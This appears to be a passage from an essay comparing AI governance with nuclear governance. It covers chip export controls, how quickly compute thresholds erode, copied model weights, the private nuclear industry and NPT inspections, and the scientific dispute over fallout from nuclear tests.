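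In one respect chips are easier to control than uranium. A state can look for uranium on its own territory, as the Soviet Union did, but it has to buy the most advanced chips or learn to make them, which very few companies can do at present. Developers also need more and more computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. The paper proposes tracking chips from factory to user through a global registry, checking the identity of buyers and building limits into the hardware.

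Horowitz and Kahn emphasise smuggling and Chinese substitutes, which both count against such plans. Klyman and Piliero say that Nvidia itself has repeatedly circumvented American export controls. Horowitz and Kahn add in AI Frontiers that if the controls can only delay the spread of AI, a government has to decide how to use the extra time.

Chips are also hard to control because people can use them remotely. A uranium enrichment plant has to ship its product to the customer, but a Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre abroad, train a model there and download the weights without importing a single chip. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote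 Access* (2026).

There is some evidence that losing this access would hurt. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses the access entirely. If they are right, chip controls can cause a significant delay, but Moonshot would probably carry on.

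### How long a compute threshold lasts

The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1945, so inspectors can use the same threshold for decades.

The compute needed for a given AI capability falls quickly because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

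Suppose that governments consider some capability dangerous, and that training a model to have it takes 10^26 operations today. They leave a tenfold safety margin and require a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations. If C₀ is the compute needed today and h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The margin is gone once this has fallen by a factor of ten, which takes t = h × log₂10, or about 3.3 times the halving time h. If h is 8 months, that is about 27 months. After that, a developer could legally train the dangerous model without a licence.

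| Halving time | Compute needed after 2 years | Compute needed after 5 years | Tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1/28 of today's | 1/4,096 of today's | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1/8 of today's | 1/181 of today's | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1/3.3 of today's | 1/20 of today's | 47 months |

If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had halved every 8 months from August 1945, it would have fallen from the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb to about a fifth of a gram by the Geneva conference ten years later, too little for any system of material accounting to track.

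The estimate describes past progress in predicting text, so the rate for other capabilities, or for the next few years, could be quite different. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a tenfold margin would disappear in under four years.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, using tests of general capability to see when developers can reach a given level with less compute. But a lower threshold covers more people. At the 8-month rate, a training run that occupies 10,000 chips today would need about 55 of the same chips in five years, for the same length of time. Far more organisations can afford 55 chips than 10,000, and 55 are much easier to hide. Barnard and colleagues were relieved that nobody could make a bomb from clay, but the input needed for any fixed level of AI capability becomes easier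 to obtain every year.

Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training runs of the day. This would keep the number of regulated developers small, since the leaders keep using more compute. It would make sense if the worst dangers came only from the newest models, or if defenders with better models could protect everyone else from the older ones. But it would not stop a capability that is dangerous in itself from spreading a few years later.

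### Copied blueprints and copied weights

Chip controls also become much less useful once someone has trained a model. A spy who copied the design of the Nagasaki bomb still needed the plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has a working system. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive.

Stealing an AI model's weights is more like stealing a warhead than a blueprint, but the problem is worse because the thief can make as many copies as he likes, whereas a stolen warhead is only one weapon. The owner also still has the weights after the theft, so he may not notice it.

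Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so often nobody needs to steal them. The best of these open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous version had scored only 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If the model turns out to be more dangerous than Moonshot thought, the company cannot recall it, just as Groves could not take back anything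 in the Smyth Report after it was published.

Chips still matter after a model is released, because running it requires them. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, but running thousands at once takes a great deal. Controls on chips could therefore limit how much a thief or a hostile state does with a copied model. They can't prevent small-scale use, though, and a single copy may be enough to help plan an attack.

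Secrecy about AI methods is unlikely to be enough. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project's security, expects important ideas about AI to leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind. Protecting a model's weights is a narrower task, since a developer can keep them on a few well-defended machines. But the protection has to work every time, and it achieves nothing if the developer, or a competitor with a similar model, chooses to publish its weights.

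### The four questions applied to knowledge

Scientific knowledge was about as hard to keep secret in the nuclear case as it is in AI. The physics was public from 1945 and the chemistry of plutonium from the 1950s, and by 1967 three people new to weapons work had produced a plausible bomb design from open literature. Practical skill spread more slowly, as Libya's failure to build a bomb shows.

Governments avoided this obstacle rather than removing it. They continued to classify weapon designs, but the system of international control did not depend on keeping those designs secret.

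Knowledge of how to build a bomb could not be kept secret, so nuclear governance concentrated on fissile material, which is hard to make and which every bomb needs in roughly the same amount.

AI offers the same means of control, or a workable substitute, only in part. Chips can be a bottleneck for training the most advanced models, at least for some years, but they will constrain training less as it becomes more efficient, and they do not stop anyone from copying a finished model. The nuclear precedent therefore refutes the claim that a technology is ungovernable because its science is public, but not the stronger objection that the dangerous product is itself information. Any agreement meant to stop dangerous models from spreading would have to take effect before someone publishes or steals the weights.

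## A private and profitable nuclear industry

Governments built the first atomic bombs, but by the time states negotiated the NPT in the late 1960s, nuclear technology also had a commercial industry, whose objections shaped the rules on inspection. Nuclear governance therefore had to deal with commercial interests, which critics cite as a reason why similar rules would not work for AI. They argue that private firms build the most capable AI and have secrets to protect and money to lose.

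### From state monopoly to private reactors

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made it the owner of all fissile material in the United States. The AEC also owned every plant that produced the material, apart from research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who already had fissile material had to give up ownership for compensation. Companies could run the AEC's plants under contract but had to accept frequent inspections by AEC staff.

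Eight years later Congress opened the industry to private companies, mainly for reasons of foreign policy. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the country had no urgent need for more electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake it in civilian reactors. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" in which countries short of energy might turn to the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower also expected other countries to master the technology on their own soon. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) write in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that he saw American nuclear science as an asset that would lose value, and wanted to gain political and commercial benefits from it while the United States was still ahead.

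The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own and operate reactors and gave them access to previously secret technical information. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to load the fuel and start it. Congress had refused to let companies own fissile material, and a budget official complained about this to Eisenhower in a letter held by the Eisenhower Foundation. The fuel therefore still belonged to the government, but the AEC offered to lend it to companies, waive the charges for seven years and do research for them in its own laboratories.

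Few companies rushed into nuclear power. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, said in 1954 that nuclear electricity could be "too cheap to meter", but Walker and Wellock call this a flight of fancy that neither his agency nor the industry shared. Participants at a 1957 management conference expected no quick profits for another decade. Some Democrats in Congress were so impatient that they wanted the government to build six large reactors itself. The House rejected their bill in 1956 by only twelve votes.

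Companies also worried about accidents. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but a disaster near a city could cost much more. In 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that his company would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless the government helped. That year Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson didn't want to give the industry unlimited cover, so he chose the $500 million figure, rather arbitrarily. The government still provided almost nine-tenths of the total cover.

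The AEC had to both promote and regulate the industry, and it tended to put promotion first. Willard Libby, another commissioner, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that makes more fissile material than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert safety committee advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the commissioners decided on a construction permit, Strauss told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. They granted the permit despite the committee's advice, by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before starting the reactor.

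The commercial breakthrough came in 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to create a market. Its main rival, Westinghouse, responded with fixed-price offers of its own, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. They did get their market, as Walker and Wellock's figures for American orders show:

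| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The AEC's regulators could not keep up with their work. Between 1965 and 1970 their staff grew by about 50 percent and their caseload by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Even so, one utility executive compared the licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition.

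Congress ended compulsory government ownership of nuclear fuel in August 1964. President Lyndon Johnson said in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) that the government would keep the control it needed. Section 20 of the law, which CustomsMobile reproduces, preserved the government's existing powers to regulate the material and control its export, so a utility could own its uranium but still needed permission to use it or send it abroad.

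### The export trade

American reactor makers had welcomed the 1954 act partly because some foreign countries needed new sources of energy sooner than the United States did. The US government also wanted exports. By 1961 it had signed 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on nuclear research, with 37 countries and the city of West Berlin. According to Holl and colleagues, the AEC preferred bilateral agreements to working through an international agency because bilateral agreements gave the United States more economic and political leverage. All the agreements included safeguards that the AEC considered satisfactory.

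Eisenhower gave most of his support to Euratom, the joint nuclear organisation of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. His administration expected American companies to profit by selling it equipment. These hopes faded for a time, as European coal production rose and cheap oil arrived from the Middle East. But four days after signing the 1964 fuel law, Johnson was promoting American reactors again. In his *Filmed Message to Delegates of the Third International Conference* (1964), on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, he announced that Americans had learned to build large reactors whose electricity would be competitive.

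West Germany and Japan were building their own nuclear industries and hoped to compete in this market. Their companies therefore studied the draft NPT for anything that might put them at a disadvantage.

### Fears of industrial espionage

Under the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors would visit civilian plants in West Germany but would have no right to enter those of the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. Many West Germans thought this would damage their industry. Hughes (1967), the head of the US State Department's intelligence bureau, reported in a secret memorandum, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a fear that inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. Some critics also expected the Soviet Union to obstruct German research by claiming that civilian projects had a military purpose.

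Another complaint was that the nuclear-armed states would gain commercially from their weapons research, while everyone else gave up this "spin-off". The president of the Federation of German Industry was among those worried about losing these benefits. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told members of parliament that the treaty would harm German industry and science. But Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert, told the cabinet's defence council that the lack of spin-off would not damage civilian research, and reportedly reassured most of the ministers.

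Hughes thought the deepest objections were political and military rather than commercial, especially the fear of permanent inferiority to Britain and France and the suspicion that Washington and Moscow had made a deal behind West Germany's back. A US briefing paper from the following month, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traced all the German objections to a reluctance to give up the bomb for ever while the Soviet Union blocked German reunification.

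American officials had reason to prefer this explanation because it made the commercial complaints easier to dismiss. But the complaints persisted. When a West German ambassador declared industrial espionage a dead issue, a foreign ministry official named Ramisch contradicted him, according to the diplomatic *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*. The fear of espionage was probably genuine but secondary. If so, the NPT is weaker evidence that governments can overrule a determined industry, because business was only part of the opposition and diplomats could satisfy businesses separately.

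### What the treaty gave industry

The Western powers first tried reassurance, pointing out that a country could veto any particular inspector and suggesting that Euratom's inspectors might do the work during a transition period. An official U.S. State Department history records that American negotiators insisted on letting Euratom's safeguards continue. The Wilson Center's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967) notes that the United States also put some of West Germany's suggestions into the draft.

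The final treaty contains two promises to industry. Article III(3) requires that safeguards not hamper a country's economic or technological development or international cooperation on peaceful nuclear activities. Article IV commits members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for civilian nuclear energy. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a lecture on the treaty, presents Article IV as a duty on the nuclear powers to share peaceful technology without reservation. This is a broad interpretation, because the article also requires members to respect the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons.

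The details of inspection came later. In June 1970 an IAEA committee began to draft a model agreement for countries joining the NPT, with West Germany represented by Werner Ungerer. The agency's Board approved the result, known as INFCIRC/153, in 1971, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), and the agency published it the next year. The IAEA text limits inspectors in several ways:

- They should measure the flow of nuclear material at agreed "strategic points", with instruments where possible.
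- They may ask only for the minimum information they need. A state can keep especially sensitive designs at home and let the agency examine them there.
- A state can reject a proposed inspector, and the agency must then suggest someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct the work, the Board can consider the matter.
- The agency must protect trade secrets and may not pass what it learns to other states.
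- Full safeguards do not apply to mining or the processing of ore.

The IAEA's earlier rules had already promised to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The main change was to focus on a few points in each plant where inspectors could count nuclear material without studying everything else, so companies could keep much of their technology to themselves. But with this limited view, inspectors could also miss more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, former inspectors publicly questioned whether safeguards would have caught a diversion there in time.

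Johnson had meanwhile tried to answer the charge of discrimination. On 2 December 1967 he offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants, except those directly important to national security. The offer covered private companies, including utilities and makers of nuclear fuel. Carter (1978), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, explained that Johnson had wanted to show that safeguards would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. Britain made a similar offer.

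Few inspections followed. More than ten years after Johnson's speech, Carter was still asking the Senate to approve the necessary agreement. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) attributes the shortage of inspections mainly to cost. In 1996, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that inspecting all nuclear material in the five recognised weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with 8,200 for the IAEA's existing work. The agency saw little benefit in checking whether a country that already had nuclear weapons was diverting civilian material to make them. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, its head until 2009, it added inspections in weapon states only if they had a specific benefit or a member state would pay for them.

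The offers nevertheless helped make the treaty acceptable. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. Japan signed in 1970 but waited until 1976 to ratify, after securing inspection terms comparable to those of the Euratom countries. But most companies in the leading nuclear states never faced the international inspections that their foreign rivals had to accept.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

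Civilian exports also helped India build a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. Indian scientists separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear test on 18 May 1974. The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise.

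People had seen the danger before. Pugwash's *Control of Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1968), the programme for a conference of scientists, proposed that reactor exporters agree to sell only to countries that promised to sell the resulting plutonium to an international organisation. Exporters had also begun to coordinate under the NPT, which requires safeguards on certain exports. In early 1973, American and Soviet officials compared lists of the items that should trigger this requirement, according to the NonPro Archive's *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023). But those talks concerned the NPT's rules, and neither India nor France, a major exporter, belonged to the treaty at the time.

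After the Indian test, seven exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to demand safeguards on listed exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. If only one exporter demanded strict conditions, it would lose orders to rivals, so exporters had a commercial reason to adopt the same ones.

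Even so, commercial interests continued to limit what the suppliers would do. By 1976 American pressure had stopped Taiwan and South Korea from acquiring reprocessing plants, but it failed to stop West Germany's plan to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil. The group did not require buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards until 1992. In 2008 it exempted India from that requirement, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

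### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

The Indian case shows that civilian trade can contribute to a bomb, but not how often it does. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He tested whether countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build the bomb, allowing for other influences such as military threats.

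Fuhrmann found that civilian assistance raised the likelihood of both, especially for countries facing security threats. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, seemed to increase the risk. He argued that assistance makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to start one.

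But it is hard to tell whether the civilian help or the interest in a bomb came first. A government that already wants the option of a bomb has a good reason to seek civilian help, so its agreements will predict a weapons programme without having caused it. Controlling for known threats only partly solves this problem, because researchers cannot directly observe a government's ambitions.

Also, only about seven countries built their first bomb between 1950 and 2000, so a few unusual cases can change the estimate considerably. Christoph Bluth and three other scholars, including Matthew Kroenig, debated the findings with Fuhrmann in 2010. Kroenig's research focuses on "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing, or the supply of weapons-grade material. If most of the proliferation risk comes from this kind of help, governments can sell ordinary reactors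 much more safely than Fuhrmann's results imply.

Nicholas Miller challenged the belief that nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepted that a civilian programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb. But he argued that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and that it depends on foreign fuel and equipment, which sanctions can cut off.

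Fuhrmann and Miller could both be partly right, because Fuhrmann counts agreements, including many with countries that never built a power station, while Miller looks at countries with nuclear energy programmes. A country that gets training and a research reactor may gain useful skills without becoming dependent on imports. India's reactor came with little more than a promise, so both would consider that kind of deal risky.

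### Companies that own the dangerous technology

The history of the nuclear industry shows that international rules can work when private companies are involved. It is weaker evidence that they can work when companies own the most dangerous technology. American contractors helped to make nuclear weapons, and DuPont built the reactors that produced plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, but the government owned both the weapons and the reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse sold nuclear power stations but owned no warheads.

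AI has no such division. The model a company sells to its customers is often the one that worries governments, and Klyman and Piliero's figures show that companies built nearly all the notable models in 2023. The US government owned all fissile material before it let companies into the nuclear business, whereas AI companies developed their models first and governments are now trying to gain control over them.

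Trade secrets are also harder to protect in AI. An inspector can weigh uranium without learning how a centrifuge works, but inspecting an AI model might require examining its training methods and weights, which are the company's main secrets. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips. They hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the need for visits. But they admit that checking compliance could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry.

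Governments may also know less than the companies. The AEC had its own laboratories and reactors, which gave it some independent expertise even when it was short of staff. By contrast, Backovsky and Bryson report that some experts at the Global Partnership for AI, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020, believed technology companies did not take governments seriously because governments understood so little about the technology. These experts thought governments had created the body to negotiate better with the companies.

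Governments can still force AI companies to obey. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

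The government deprived Anthropic of the use of its best models for 19 days without owning the company or its computers. This is strong evidence against the idea that governments cannot control AI companies. Export control is also the kind of power that the United States kept over nuclear fuel when it allowed private ownership in 1964.

However, the government acted against an American company under American law. It would have had less power over a foreign company, and it could not have withdrawn a model whose weights people around the world had already downloaded. The United States has shown that it can control its AI companies, but the same administration has told the Security Council that it opposes new global governance of AI.

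### The four questions applied to private industry

Private industry was an obstacle to nuclear governance, but a weaker one than it is to AI governance. Nuclear companies had money at stake and influence over their regulators. But they did not own nuclear weapons, and they depended on the government for licences, liability cover and, until 1964, fuel.

Governments only partly overcame this obstacle. They won industry's acceptance by limiting inspections and promising to share civilian technology, and after 1974 the exporting countries agreed on common conditions of sale. This took years and left gaps, but it brought the civilian plants of West Germany and Japan under international inspection.

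Inspection worked partly because inspectors could check material without learning much about a company's methods, and partly because governments already controlled the fuel and its export. The treaty also required very little of companies in the countries that led the technology. Inspectors went mainly to their foreign rivals. Johnson's offer made this easier to accept but led to few inspections in the United States.

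Governments could use some of the same means with AI. They can license exports, and the events of June 2026 show that they can act quickly. They could also promise to protect trade secrets, though that promise would be harder to keep. But the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so an agreement that mostly exempted the leading countries, as the NPT did, would miss the companies that matter most. Washington and Beijing would have to accept inspections of their own companies like those the nuclear powers mainly imposed on others.

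## Experts who disagreed about the danger

Stewart and other critics argue that governments will not act together on AI while experts still dispute how dangerous it is. Nuclear experts disagreed too. They argued between 1933 and 1941 over whether anyone could build a bomb, in the late 1940s over whether the bomb had changed war, and from 1954 to 1963 over how many people would fall ill from fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear tests spread around the world. The fallout dispute matters most here because states signed a treaty while it was still going on.

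### Whether a bomb was possible

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way to do it, a chain reaction carried by neutrons. But he didn't know of any element that would sustain one.

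The discovery of fission in uranium in December 1938 gave Leo Szilard a candidate for an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret from Germany, but Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. By Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical, because it would need uranium-235, and he thought separating enough of it would take the industrial effort of a whole country.

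Experiments and calculations settled the matter fairly quickly. Within months, physicists in New York and Paris had found that fission releases spare neutrons. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low, but it persuaded the British government to investigate, and in 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Bohr was partly right, since the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

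While the physicists were unsure, Britain and the United States started secret programmes, largely because they feared that Germany had one. Governments did not negotiate with their rivals during this time, so the episode gives no evidence that states can agree on rules before experts agree on whether a danger is real.

### Whether the bomb had changed war

The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who had advised the navy during the war, published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* in 1948. He argued that the atomic bombs of the day could not defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union by themselves, since Germany had kept fighting under more than a million tons of ordinary bombs.

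Blackett accepted what had happened at Hiroshima but disagreed with American strategists about what it meant for a long war between large countries. That depended on how many bombs each side had and how much damage it could absorb. His view was reasonable while the United States had a small stock of Hiroshima-sized weapons, but it became much harder to defend once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, which can be a thousand times as powerful.

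### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Its planners had expected 6 megatons. The explosion sucked up coral, which fell as radioactive dust on inhabited islands. American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel, but took two days to reach the people of Rongelap and Utirik.

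The dust also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The secret became public when the sick fishermen returned to port two weeks later. The Japanese press called the dust "ashes of death", and Distillations credits the incident with bringing the word "fallout" into general use.

The AEC, which ran the American tests, tried to calm people. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave a press conference on 31 March. Several of the assurances that Strauss (1954), in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, offered turned out to be wrong, as documents collected by the National Security Archive make clear:

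| What Strauss told the press | What later emerged |
|---|---|
| The boat must have been well inside the danger area | It was 14 miles outside |
| The fishermen's skin lesions probably came from chemicals in the coral | The crew had received about 290 roentgens of radiation, when the limit for AEC staff was 3.9 |
| The only contaminated fish were those on the boat | An American cannery found three radioactive tuna imported from Japan |
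| Doctors expected no illness among the islanders | The effects on the health of people from Rongelap were severe |

Strauss may have believed some of this at the time. But officials also hid bad news. In May the AEC's medical division warned privately that some of the fishermen might not recover, and in July the State Department decided not to tell its embassy in Tokyo about the tuna. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease, which the radiation may have made worse. The United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation the following January.

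Strauss also told Americans that the extra radiation in the United States was far below any level that could harm people, animals or crops. Scientists spent the next nine years arguing over whether any level was harmless.

### Whether small doses do harm

Experts agreed that large doses of radiation kill, but they disagreed about the danger of the fine fallout that large nuclear explosions throw into the stratosphere, which drifts down over the whole planet for years. Strontium-90 in this fallout behaves chemically like calcium, so people take it in with milk and vegetables and it lodges in their bones. The average person received less radiation from fallout than from natural sources such as cosmic rays and rocks.

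Scientists had two main hypotheses about such small doses. Some believed in a threshold, a dose below which radiation does no harm at all. Others thought that harm is proportional to dose however small the dose is, so that a thousandth of the radiation carries a thousandth of the risk. On the proportional view, the expected number of victims is:

cases = N × d × k

where N is the number of people exposed, d is their average dose and k is the risk per unit of dose. Spreading the same radiation over more people makes no difference to the total. With a threshold, the total could be zero, provided nobody's dose is above it.

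Geneticists mostly accepted that inherited damage was proportional to radiation dose, because a single change to a gene can be passed on. It was harder to establish whether the same was true of cancer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957) summarised the evidence. Leukaemia had increased roughly in proportion to dose among X-ray patients and survivors of the atomic bombings. But the human evidence on bone cancer came from 44 adults who had taken radium as a medicine decades earlier. Doctors could reliably estimate the dose for only one of those who developed the cancer, and it was about 1,000 times natural background radiation. Three other people had received three or four times that dose without developing it.

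The Federation's committee, trying to reconcile the two camps, found that they mostly agreed on the measurements. It drew two conclusions from the same data. If testing continued at its current rate, the average dose to people's bones would rise to about half the natural background, which was roughly one two-thousandth of the smallest dose known to have accompanied a bone cancer. But if harm was proportional to dose, the tests up to 1956 alone would cause leukaemia or bone cancer in 60,000 people. The committee considered both statements correct but a little extreme. It also observed that people who valued the tests for national security tended to call the danger "negligible", while those who wanted a test ban as a step towards peace tended to call it "alarming".

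### How a tiny risk becomes 10,000 victims

Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked through the implications of the view that harm is proportional to radiation dose. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that enters every living thing and has a half-life of more than 5,000 years. Cosmic rays also produce carbon-14, so in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) could use its known natural concentration to estimate the dose from a bomb.

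He then needed the risk per roentgen. About 2 percent of babies had a hereditary disease, and he took natural radiation to be responsible for about 5 percent of these cases. People received about 10 roentgens of natural radiation over a lifetime. This gave a risk of 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or 1 in 10,000 per roentgen. For an explosion of one megaton, the rest of the calculation runs like this:

| Step | Result |
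|---|---|
| Carbon-14 dose, added up over thousands of years | 0.00075 roentgen |
| Multiply by a future world population of 30 billion | 22.5 million person-roentgens |
| Multiply by 1 in 10,000 for hereditary disease | about 2,200 cases |
| Triple this to include cancer and other harm | about 6,600 cases |
| Add half as much again for strontium and caesium | about 10,000 cases |

The carbon-14 decays over an average of about 8,000 years, so someone who lives for 70 years receives less than a hundredth of that 0.00075 roentgen. On Sakharov's figures, the chance that it harms them is about 1 in 500 million. But if the population is 30 billion and each person lives for 70 years, more than 3 trillion people would live during those 8,000 years, and the carbon-14 would harm nearly 7,000 of them.

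Sakharov estimated the total number of victims from all tests so far at 500,000. He dismissed the argument that natural radiation was stronger. He pointed out that the two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, and nobody thought that made war normal.

Sakharov's estimate has held up surprisingly well. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, Frank von Hippel (2022) scaled it up to cover every atmospheric test up to the last one in 1980, and got about 3 million victims. Using more recent figures for dose and risk, he calculated between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov assumed too many future people but too low a risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Both estimates assume that harm is proportional to dose, so their agreement does not test that assumption. No one will be able to count the victims either, because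 the extra cases will be lost among the far larger number of cancers and genetic diseases with other causes.

### Pauling against Teller

The American chemist Linus Pauling reached similar conclusions. In 1958 he estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious physical or mental defects. In January of that year he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, had given the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries.

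His best-known opponent was Edward Teller, who had helped develop the American hydrogen bomb. Teller and a colleague, Albert Latter, wrote that small doses of radiation might not be harmful and might conceivably even help. They claimed that a watch with a luminous dial could expose its wearer to far more radiation than fallout did, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

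Pauling and Teller debated on live television in San Francisco on 20 February 1958. Pauling told viewers that testing at the current rate would give 15,000 children a year disease-causing mutations. Teller replied that nobody had proved any such damage with "decent and clear statistics", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate*. He promised that further tests would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. He ended with an emotional appeal about Hungary, where he was born, and the need to stay strong against the Soviet Union.

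Teller was right about the statistics, but they did less to undermine Pauling's estimates than he implied. Even if those estimates were correct, the extra cases would be too few to show up in health records, so their absence from the records was not evidence against the estimates. The "clean" bomb was only a partial answer. Sakharov calculated that fusion releases about as many neutrons as fission for the same energy, so even a bomb with no fission would produce carbon-14.

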